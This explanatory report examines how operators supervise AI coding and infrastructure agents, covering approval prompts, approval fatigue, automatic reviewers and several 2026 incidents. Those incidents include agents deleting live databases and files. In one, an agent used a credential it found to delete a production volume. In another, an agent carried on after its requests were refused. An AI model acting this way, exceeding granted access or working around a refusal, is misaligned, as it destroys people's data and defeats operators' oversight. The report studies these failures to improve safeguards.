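Companies have measured how AI tools affect incidents, and the results are favourable. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent that investigates failures in large-scale infrastructure. Among several thousand incidents, the median time from detecting a problem to containing it was about a third as long when engineers had used the agent, though they may have used it on easier problems. A separate analysis compared teams before and after they got workflows for the agent written by their own experts. Incidents handled with the agent's help took about 52% less time (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%). Staffing and the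 mix of incidents may also have changed, but those changes are unlikely to explain all of such a large effect.

*DrP* (2025) describes a system at Meta that automates investigations. In three test scenarios, engineers following the recommended manual procedure needed between 4 and 20 steps, while engineers using the system needed only one, reading its findings. The paper reports that the system lets less experienced engineers handle complex investigations.

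These benefits count against any suggestion that AI has already made incident response worse overall. But neither result shows what engineers knew about the system afterwards or how they would manage without the tool.

Average times can also hide the incidents Chapman is worried about. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and each takes an hour. An agent cuts 95 of them to 25 minutes but can't solve the other five. Those five now take two hours because the engineers have lost track of what the system is doing. The average still falls by half, to about 30 minutes. Whether the company is better off depends on how much damage those five incidents do. A company that reports only averages or medians could not tell whether this was happening.

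### The live system's state

No operator in these studies was asked what state a running system was in after an agent had worked on it. The studies provide good evidence that people often understand code less well when AI writes it, although the size of the loss varies and some measures show none. There is also good evidence that people can learn less when they use AI for a new task, but not that experienced people lose existing skills. Whether operators lose track of live systems must still be inferred from these results, the process-control experiments and the fact that people can't know about a change they never saw.

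Part of the reason may be that researchers have concentrated on how good the agents are. *SREGym* (2026), for example, tests operations agents on simulated failures, with no human operator involved. It scores whether the agent finds the cause, whether it fixes the problem and how long it takes.

Testing operators' awareness would not be especially difficult. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a suitable setting, in which eight engineers took turns on call, first without an agent and then for eight weeks with an agent that worked on every incident. At the end of each shift, researchers could ask the engineer which machine was live, when the web process had last restarted and what had changed since Monday, then check the answers against the system. They could also ask how sure the engineer was of each answer, to distinguish engineers who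 are confidently wrong from those who know their information is out of date.

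## When operators notice what an agent has done

The closest available evidence of what operators know about a live system after an agent has worked on it comes from public accounts by people whose agents caused trouble. These operators describe what they had believed and when they learned otherwise. Their accounts are one-sided and leave out the times when nothing went wrong, but they concern real systems, and some include logs.

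### Thirty episodes from public bug reports

Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, studied reports that users of three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) posted on GitHub. A search found 1,161 candidate reports. Yan screened 106 of them and reconstructed 30 episodes in which the agent, or a control on it, had not behaved as the user expected.

No report described anyone noticing the problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 noticed only after it had done damage.

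The figure of zero is partly due to how Yan chose the episodes. Each had to involve an action or change with real consequences, so a case where someone read a bad command and refused it would not normally have qualified. The figure of 16 may also be too high, because people are more likely to report damage than a near miss.

Before letting an agent carry on without asking, people form an idea of what it can't or won't do, which Yan calls the *perceived control contract*. It might rest on a rule that software enforces, on a written instruction that the model may or may not follow, or simply on the agent's good behaviour so far. People tend to treat all of these as one boundary. Yan found four ways in which they were wrong about it:

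- In 17 episodes, a control worked as its makers had built it, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it.
- In five, the person relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it.
- In five, the person did not know that the agent or tool could do such a thing at all.
- In three, the person understood the control correctly and it failed.

One developer, for example, had written safety rules that covered one way of opening files but not another. The agent used the other way and corrupted a file. The developer noticed days later, after the damaged version had reached the backups, so restoring from a backup brought the damage back. In another case, a mode meant for screen sharing turned off someone's permission settings for three days, while the tool's own diagnostic reported no problem.

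Yan adds to earlier research on mode awareness by arguing that a person working with an agent can know which setting is on without knowing what it covers. Making existing controls more reliable would therefore have fixed few of these failures, and Yan thinks showing people what each control covers would have fixed more. The argument depends on where one draws the line between an unclear control and a broken one, and a developer whose safety rules silently didn't apply might well call them broken.

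Yan made that distinction alone. An AI assistant proposed some of the categories, and Yan did not do a planned second round of coding to check for consistency. Yan deliberately chose well-documented episodes and stopped reading while new kinds of failure were still appearing. The study therefore helps explain how people lose track of an agent, but it can't show how often this happens or which of the three products is safest.

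### Why stopping the agent may not be enough

People fully contained the problem by stepping in in only six of the 30 episodes, partly contained it in eight, and failed to contain it in eight. In five episodes the person did not try, and in three the outcome is unknown.

Stopping an agent prevents its next action, but doesn't reverse the last one or show how far the agent got. By then there may be several records of the work: the agent's conversation, the files on the disk, and whatever an outside service has already done. These normally agree, but an interruption can leave them inconsistent, and the operator then has to work out which one is correct.

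Yan describes several versions of this problem. One person typed "STOP" when an agent began making edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped, but then undid its edits with a command that can also destroy unsaved work, without first checking for any. In another case, one part of the agent's software reported an error although another part had already made the change. The error message prompted the person to try again, which duplicated the work.

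A third person had finished a job after an unexpected shutdown. After two more restarts, the recent conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint was back on the screen with a Continue button. The person didn't press it, because the agent might have repeated steps that had already had real effects. Yan sums up the question for people in this position as "which version of the state is real?"

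The operator of the ticket service could face the same question after stopping an agent that was moving customers to machine B. The conversation might show the move as cancelled even though half the customers are already on machine B. The operator would have to check both machines, and if they had not looked at either for weeks, they would have little to compare the results with.

Yan derives three design requirements from the episodes:

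1. *Show where a permission applies.* When a person delegates a job, the interface should show which part of the agent enforces each limit, which actions it covers and for how long, and what can switch it off.
2. *Make the result of stopping visible.* The interface should separate completed actions from cancelled ones, and mark retries so that they can't do the same work twice.
3. *State which state a recovery restores.* Before offering to continue, the interface should show what the agent will repeat. It should also distinguish restoring the conversation from restoring the files or an outside system.

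Yan presents these as requirements that still need testing. The second and third would directly help operators maintain situation awareness because they concern what has happened to the system, whereas the first concerns what the agent might do next.

### Four losses in 2026

There are fuller accounts of some larger losses, including one in which the operator held an outdated belief at the decisive moment. Alexey Grigorev, who founded the online course provider DataTalks.Club, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. One evening in February, he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of the ones it manages.

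Grigorev thought that Terraform's list of existing resources was stored online, but it was on his old computer. Terraform therefore treated the cloud as empty and began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete the duplicates. While it was deleting them, he copied the old list to his new computer so that the agent could compare the two lists.

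Grigorev did not notice the agent replacing Terraform's new list with the old one. The agent then proposed deleting everything on the list as a cleaner way to finish the job. Grigorev still believed this would remove only the duplicates, as it would have before the swap, so he let the agent go ahead. It deleted the course platform's live database and the rest of its infrastructure. He found out when he checked the platform and it was down.

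Amazon's control panel recorded that a backup had run the night before, but Grigorev could not open the backup. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. As Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out, Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it. His mental model of Terraform was good, but he did not know which list the program was using that night.

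In April, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its production database in nine seconds. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a password or key. It looked for another key, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

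That key gave access to the whole account at Railway, the company that hosted the database, but Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses and believed it could do nothing else. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but still didn't know more than 30 hours later whether the company could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

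Crane also believed that the recent backups had been lost along with the database. Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that the company keeps separate copies at another site. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

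The third loss, in late July, came about ten minutes into the session. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands. The agent used a database tool that needs a disposable database, but gave it the address of the live one. The tool emptied all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and most of the site's other content.

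The developer presumably knew the database was live but did not expect the agent to treat it as disposable. In a post quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer complained that weaker models had worked on the same project and never wiped anything. The developer learned of the loss when the agent reported, within minutes, that it had destroyed the database. Backups held only part of the data, so the developer had to rebuild some of the site and repopulate it.

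Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something") that another developer lost 48,218 files in 103 seconds in September. The developer had asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of a project, and the agent wrote a script to delete everything in the old copy. But the copy contained 614 links to folders in the live project, and the script followed them and deleted the live files too.

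The agent had completed ten repair jobs on the project without trouble, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The developer had told it to leave the original files alone, and presumably believed that work on the copy could not affect them. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer to stop and read its message. The script had also damaged the project's version history, which still listed thousands of file names but no longer held their contents. Recovery needed an up-to-date copy stored elsewhere, which the developer admitted not having. Nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss.

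In the July and September cases, the developer found out because the agent reported its own mistake. Futurism describes a similar case, in which an agent deleted almost two decades of a man's family photos and then told him. Quick reports like these are valuable, but an agent can only report damage it has recognised. In February, Grigorev learned of the deletion from the website, not from the agent.

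### Whether a better-informed operator would have prevented the losses

Each of these operators did not know a fact that would probably have made them act differently. Tighter limits on the agent could also have prevented each loss.

| Loss | What the operator did not know | When knowing it would have helped | Limit that could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course platform, February | The agent had replaced Terraform's list | Before the final deletion | Deletion protection on the live database |
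| PocketOS, April | The key could delete databases | Before the agent found the key | A key that could only change web addresses |
| Personal website, July | The agent was about to use the live database as a disposable one | Before the agent ran the tool | No permission to change the live database |
| Project files, September | The test copy contained links to live files | Before the agent ran its script | No permission to change files outside the test copy |

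Nearly any accident looks preventable if one imagines the operator knowing the crucial fact, so it is fairer to ask whether delegating the work is why they didn't know it.

In February, Grigorev would have known which list Terraform was using if he had put the file in place himself. He was paying attention and ready to step in, since he had stopped the agent earlier that evening when the list of new resources looked wrong. He would very probably have stopped it again if he had known about the swap. However, he already thought the list was online before the agent did anything, so delegation explains only his second mistake, which was not knowing about the swap.

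The April loss fits this explanation badly. Crane had created the key himself but did not know what it could do, because Railway's set-up process gave no warning. He writes that he would never have stored the key if he had known. Better information when he set up the key would therefore have prevented the loss. Once the agent had begun the deletion, nobody could have reacted in nine seconds.

The other two cases are less clear. A person running the tool in July would have had to enter the live database's address where the tool expected the address of a disposable database, and might have noticed the mistake. But the tool's documentation warns people against doing this, so people make this mistake too. In September, someone who had built the test copy by hand would probably have known about the links, but after ten jobs without trouble might not have thought to check them.

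Excessive permissions explain more of the losses than lack of awareness does. Limiting an agent's permissions works whether or not the operator is paying attention, and it can stop an action that takes only seconds. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. These happened most often when people had given the agent full access to their computer without using a *sandbox*, which restricts the files that its commands can reach. In these cases, the model wrongly treated the user's home folder as a temporary one.

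The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, blames people for turning protections off. It criticizes PocketOS, arguing that tools of this kind ask for approval until the user tells them not to. That criticism applies to the developer who let an agent act freely on a live database in July, but it does not quite fit PocketOS. It concerns a connection that Railway provides for agents, and the PocketOS agent instead used a key it had found to contact Railway's systems directly.

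Permissions and awareness partly overlap as explanations, because operators can only set sensible limits if they know what each permission allows. Railway offered narrower keys, but Abdelwahab concedes that its set-up process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. The narrower keys he describes mostly limit which projects a key can reach, whereas Crane wants keys that also limit what it can do there. A key restricted to PocketOS's live project might still have allowed the agent to delete its database. An operator who knew that a Railway key was "restricted" could easily have been wrong about this, much like the people in Yan's 17 episodes.

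Model error played a part in every case, since no operator had asked for live data to be deleted. Better models may make fewer such mistakes, but the July developer's experience suggests that relying on this is risky. Errors can be very simple. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* blames a mix-up between variables, the named values that a program works with. A model's mistake explains why it issued a harmful command, but not why the system carried it out.

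Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames the tools. He leads the engineering team behind the database tool in the July case, which wipes its disposable database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. He argues that agents ignore warnings if that helps them finish a job, so tools should make catastrophic actions impossible. He has a commercial reason to say this, because he was also promoting a new version of the tool that no longer needs a disposable database. But that change would have prevented the July loss however little the developer knew.

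Missing backups largely determined how much damage the deletions did, though they did not cause any of them. Better information about backups could have shortened some of the losses. Crane spent a day rebuilding bookings while Railway still had copies of the data, and Grigorev could see that a backup had run but not whether it still existed. Neither could have found out by checking the system, because the hosting company held the missing information. Grigorev has since set up a daily job that restores a backup and checks that the database works, so that he knows in advance what he can recover.

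These four cases probably understate how much awareness matters, because slow repairs, unlike sudden deletions, usually don't make the news. If operators who delegate routine work take an extra hour to find a fault, the delay may appear only in their company's internal records.

Making deletions reversible can also leave people unsure about the state of a system. When users deleted volumes on Railway's website, the company already kept them for 48 hours in case the users changed their minds. After the PocketOS incident, it did the same for deletions by other programs. A user posting as meirelon then complained to Railway, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, that deletions were not working. The user had kept rerunning the delete command because the volumes still appeared in the list during the 48 hours, even though the deletions had worked.

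## What approving a command does and does not achieve

Alexey Grigorev lost his course platform's database in February after approving a deletion that his AI agent had proposed. He thought it would remove only duplicates. Approval lets a person stop a command before it runs, but they have to know enough about the system to see that they should.

### One approval, step by step

Suppose the ticket service's live machine, machine A, develops a fault overnight, and the agent moves customers to machine B. The agent reports this in a message that the operator only skims. The next afternoon, with machine A repaired, the operator asks the agent to delete the old ticket data on the standby machine and make a fresh copy. The agent has to ask before it changes anything, so the deletion goes like this:

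1. The agent chooses a command, `rm -rf /srv/tickets/data`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. This is a new session with no memory of last night, and the agent has connected to machine B because its notes still list that machine as the standby.
2. The prompt shows the operator the command and asks whether to allow it.
3. The operator recalls or looks up the facts that matter, such as which machine the command will run on, which machine is live and whether there is a backup.
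4. The operator judges what the command will do in those circumstances and whether they want that.
5. The operator answers yes or no. Some agents offer a third answer. In Codex, for example, users can approve a type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

The command is written correctly, and an expert might type the same command to clear a standby machine. On machine A it would do what the operator asked, but on machine B it deletes the live service's data. The approval prompt doesn't name the machine, so the operator can catch the mistake only by checking which machine the command will run on, and they have no reason to check if they think they already know.

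Naming the machine in the approval prompt would help an operator who knows that machine B is now live. But an operator who still thinks machine B is the standby would find the name reassuring and approve the command.

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that approvers also have to keep track of the agent's goal, its plan and what it has done so far, and argues that current prompts give them little help with this. It draws on studies of chatbots and older automation as well as agents.

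Some mistakes are visible in the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an agent meant to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home folder, because `~` on its own is shorthand for that folder. A careful reader could have spotted this without knowing the state of the machine. But in 31 of the reports, part of the problem was a prompt that showed a command without making its effect clear. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

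### Adding the missing information

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much adding background to the approval prompt helps. They asked each of 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice entries into a file and, several steps later, asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

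Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, with a sentence connecting the earlier steps to the request | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

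People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They couldn't see the instruction that the request violated, so they were partly guessing. A user who had given the instruction might have done better. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with all the information, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description.

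Most prompts in real products are closer to the top of the table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval designs and reported that most prompts in use show the raw command on a single line, which gives the operator very little information. The operator has to supply the rest from memory.

### What a high acceptance rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither post explains how Anthropic calculated its figure, so the rise may not mean that users have become less careful.

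A high acceptance rate doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 2,000 is harmful, an approver who makes no mistakes will accept 99.95% of commands. A person who accepts 97% refuses 60 in every 2,000, but may still accept the harmful one.

Two operators with the same acceptance rate can differ greatly in how many harmful commands they stop. Suppose each answers 22,000 prompts a year, 11 of them for harmful commands, and refuses 660, which gives an acceptance rate of 97%. One refuses nine of the harmful commands, plus 651 harmless ones because they would like the work done differently. The other refuses 660 commands that look unfamiliar, none of which happens to be harmful, and so approves all 11 harmful ones.

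### Planting a dangerous command

A better test of approvers is to plant a dangerous command and see whether they refuse it. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which part of their behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command.

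Testers did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so operators of a live service would probably be more careful. Anthropic also published the figures when announcing a replacement for manual approval. But even if operators caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half of them.

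Anthropic's testers also did much worse than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who refused 45% of unsafe requests with the least informative prompt, although the danger in those requests was harder to see. The volunteers only had to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. The testers were in the middle of other work and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is much closer to how operators normally work.

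People may not realise how little they notice. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who used agents for software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

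About 77% of those surveyed said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so for requests they hadn't expected. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it depends on the danger being visible in the request. The operator who asked for a deletion on the standby machine expects a delete command and so isn't alarmed when one appears.

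Attackers may also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Standing permissions and interruptions

A third of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command, which is a command typed as text, like those in the ticket service.

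Such permissions can cover more than they seem to. For example, some users let the agent run any command beginning with `python`. This allows it to do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or change settings as easily as a shell command can, though the operator may remember the rule as permission to run tests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had a rule like this.

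Anthropic found that experienced users turn off approval more often than new users, and notes that some of them may be changing the settings to suit themselves as they get to know the product, rather than tiring of prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn, however, that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a preference and start approving similar commands automatically, because someone who has clicked "allow" fifty times may have been in a hurry.

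Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users have less need to interrupt because they approve each step before it happens. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work.

Interrupting an agent can work well when a long job is going wrong, and it lets the operator respond to results instead of guessing at them. But it only works if someone is watching and the harmful step is slow enough to stop. The deletion of PocketOS's database took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to interrupt. When a command needs approval, the operator can take as long as they like to consider it before it runs.

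### How many harmful commands get through

This example uses invented numbers to show how much approval depends on the operator's attention. Suppose an operator answers 100 prompts a day for 220 working days a year, and one command in 2,000 is harmful. The operator then sees 22,000 prompts a year, 11 of them for harmful commands. Suppose also that a filter could reduce the prompts to five a day while still showing the operator 90% of the harmful commands.

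| Prompts a day | Harmful commands the operator sees in a year | Share of those the operator detects | Harmful commands that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 80% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 11 | 20% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 80% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 20% | 9.0 |

An operator who could stay alert through all 100 prompts would let only about two harmful commands through, fewer than with the filter. But if each decision took 39 seconds, the median for volunteers who saw a full log in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 100 prompts would take more than an hour a day, compared with about three minutes for five prompts.

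With the filter, about three harmful commands get through, compared with about nine when a tired operator works without it. The operator sees and approves two of the three, and the filter never shows them the other. The filter helps only if the operator becomes more attentive, as the last row shows. If they still detect only 20% of the harmful commands they see, slightly more get through than without the filter.

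Two papers reach similar conclusions with more elaborate models. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as they answer more requests, and finds that the safest policy is to send them only some of the risky commands. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter, and that the best policy depends on how quickly people are assumed to tire. Neither paper measured fatigue in real people.

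*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives less reason for optimism. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

- People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven.
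- In a second group, an AI model approved the safest actions and people decided on the other ten, which included all seven. They allowed 46%.
- A third group first set their own rules for when the agent should act, ask or refuse. They got 11 prompts on average, and allowed 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful, even in the second group, where most of the prompts were about something nobody had requested. But the session was short, so people had little time to get tired, and a filter might help more after 50 prompts. The third group is also hard to compare with the others because its members saw only the actions their rules told the agent to ask about. Some of the unrequested actions were probably welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed.

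### Approving a whole plan

An operator can also approve a plan instead of its individual commands. For the standby machine, the plan might be to delete the old data, copy the current data across, check the copy and restart the web process. A plan shows the purpose and order of the steps, so the operator might notice that the old copy is deleted before a new one is made, which would be hard to see when approving one command at a time.

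People seem to think harder about plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject many of these plans because they disagree about how to do the work, not because they notice a danger, but that still requires reading the plan.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, in a study with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people worked from plans, but plans helped people much less in stopping such an action once it became visible.

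A plan can also be correct when the agent is wrong about the system. "Delete the old data on the standby machine" can be what the operator wants without revealing that the agent has mistaken machine B for the standby. The agent may also depart from the plan, although some of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on the plan as an accurate guide to what the agent would do.

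One remedy is for the operator to approve the plan and then have the agent pause for confirmation at a few important points. Salerno and colleagues cite *When Should Users Check?* (2025), in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to checking only at the end, since one early mistake can spoil every later step. In the ticket service, a good place to pause would be just before the deletion, with the machine's name on the screen.

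### Approving only the exceptions

Vendors are moving towards a third arrangement, in which software approves most commands and people see only the exceptions. Since August, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in *auto mode*, where an AI model checks commands that could do serious damage and blocks the risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user.

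Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how few decisions sandboxing and AI review leave for people. Of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agents, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but an AI reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Gomes and McPeak report similar figures for Cursor, another coding agent, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats are interrupted.

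Automatic reviewers can be much better than people at stopping commands that look dangerous. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands, while the testers refused 13.6%, and it did not get worse in longer sessions. It did less well in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. Usually it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the employee had agreed to the action.

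An automatic reviewer can also lack information it needs to judge a command. At the time of that test, Anthropic's reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of those commands. Withholding the results makes it harder for the agent or a malicious web page to manipulate the reviewer. But if a status command had shown that machine B was live, the reviewer would not have seen that result. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some information about state, such as whether a code project has unsaved changes that a command would discard. Cursor's reviewer can open a file to see what a command like `python script.py` would run.

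This arrangement leaves the operator without context for the few questions that remain. Someone who has answered prompts all morning has at least seen which commands the agent proposed. An operator who gets three questions in 10,000 actions may have been doing something else for days, and each question is likely to be difficult because the software has already dealt with the easy ones. Before answering, they have to find out what the agent has been doing and what state the system is in.

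### What the operator gets from approving

Approving each command might keep operators somewhat better informed, but not as well informed as running the commands themselves. The prompt appears before the command runs, so an operator who approves `df` and moves on knows that the agent checked the disks but doesn't know that one is 94% full. Nobody seems to have tested what approvers remember about a system afterwards. Approval is also poor training for doing the work by hand. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, students who only confirmed repairs did not get better at controlling the oxygen manually.

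Approval takes only seconds, though, and it lets the operator stop a harmful command before it does damage. In the calculation above, even the operator who detects only 20% of harmful commands stops two a year. If one of those would have deleted the live ticket data, stopping it could justify the time spent on all the approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although it has made auto mode the default for most other work.

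Approval can also leave a record of who allowed which command and when. If the ticket service starts failing on Thursday, the operator or a colleague who was away can look up what the operator approved on Wednesday. The record is much more useful if it includes the machine the command ran on and the result. It can't show whether the operator understood the command they approved.

Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent from continuing the job another way, either. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, Codex stopped asking but carried on with the job. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the limits they had meant to set. An operator who refuses to let the agent delete the data folder should therefore say why. If they only click "no", the agent may try to empty the folder one file at a time, still on machine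 B.

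## When a person should run the command

An operator can approve a command in seconds, but running it often takes several minutes. Whether the extra minutes are worthwhile depends on what the operator wants from a safeguard. Running commands is probably better than approving them for keeping operators able to take over. It is not clearly better for stopping wrong actions before they do damage, and a good record can show who is responsible either way.

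### Three jobs of a safeguard

Operators can stop a wrong action only if they notice that it is wrong, whether they run the command or approve it. In Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, students who carried out repairs by hand accepted a wrong diagnosis about as often as students who only approved them. But in a job with several steps, running the commands gives an operator more chances to notice a mistake. For example, moving the ticket service's customers from machine A to machine B might take six commands. An operator who runs them one at a time could stop after the third on seeing that machine B's copy of the ticket data is an hour old, while an operator who approved all six together would not see this.

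Nobody checks a command that an operator writes and runs alone. Requiring approval adds a check, because the agent writes the command and the operator reviews it before it runs. The operator can also write the command and have the agent comment on it before the operator runs it.

Running commands prepares operators better for a takeover because people improve at what they practise, as the students who carried out repairs by hand did. But practice mostly helps with similar work, so an operator who clears logs by hand 500 times a year is hardly better prepared to move customers to machine B.

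When a person runs a command, there is also little doubt about who did it. But operators often have to answer for what their agents do as well, which may include commands they never saw. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Nolan (2026) recounts a Financial Times report about an outage at Amazon's cloud business the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and Amazon later called the outage a "user error". Agunbiade (2026) writes in *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?* that the engineer is "still on the hook" when a live system fails, however much of the work AI does.

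A record can show who decided what even when an agent runs the commands. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* (SDLC is the software development life cycle) recommends saving the request, the plan, the changes and the review in the project's history. Anyone can then look up who asked for the work, what the agent produced and who approved it.

### Four ways to run a command

Human execution covers several ways of working, which leave the operator with different amounts to decide.

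| Form | What the operator decides | What can easily go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Composing the command | What to do, how to write it and where to run it | A forgotten step, a typing slip or the wrong machine |
| Typing a suggested command | Whether to accept the suggestion, and where to run it | A copying slip, or a mistake in the suggestion |
| Pasting a suggested command | The same, but without having to read every character | Running a command without reading it |
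| Starting a reviewed script | When to run it, and what values to give it | A wrong value, or a script that no longer suits the system |

Composing the commands themselves best prepares operators to take over when the agent is unavailable. To move customers to machine B, for example, the operator has to remember to stop sales on machine A before making the final copy of the data, or the copy will miss the last few sales. An operator who types or pastes the agent's commands in the right order may never think about why the order matters. But composing also leaves the most room for mistakes, and forgetting a step is risky on a live service.

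A script that a colleague has reviewed and tested leaves fewer decisions to the operator, and it can include checks that nobody has to remember. For the ticket service, it could start only if machine B's connection limit is at least as high as machine A's. But an operator who starts the script and waits for the word "done" learns little more than one who presses Approve. For a rare, risky job, a good compromise is probably a script that stops after each step, prints the current state and waits for the operator to start the next one, because the operator then uses tested commands and still sees the state change.

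### Two outages that people caused by hand

Even experts working carefully make slips when they run commands themselves. Two well-known examples happened within a month of each other in 2017, before AI agents could do this kind of work.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the company, which hosts software projects, lost its main database. A standby server had fallen too far behind the live one to catch up, so engineers had to empty the standby's data folder and copy everything across again. They emptied the folder, but the copying program hung without explanation.

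At about 11:30 p.m., an engineer thought the earlier attempts might have left files behind and decided to empty the standby's folder again, but ran the command on the live server by mistake. The engineer noticed and stopped the command within a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes. The site was down for about 18 hours and lost around six hours of changes, affecting at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 new accounts.

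These engineers had been working on the two servers all evening, so they can hardly have been out of touch with the system. When the database refused to restart after they tried to change a setting, they even learned that someone had set its connection limit far too high almost a year earlier. Yet one of them was still wrong about which machine they were on. Another engineer, absent that night, knew that the copying program normally waits without printing anything. Knowing this would have made the second deletion unnecessary.

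In February 2017, Amazon's S3 storage service failed for many customers for more than four hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an authorised employee was following an established playbook to remove a few servers from a billing system. They entered one value incorrectly and removed many more servers than they had intended, including some that S3 needed to find and store customers' files.

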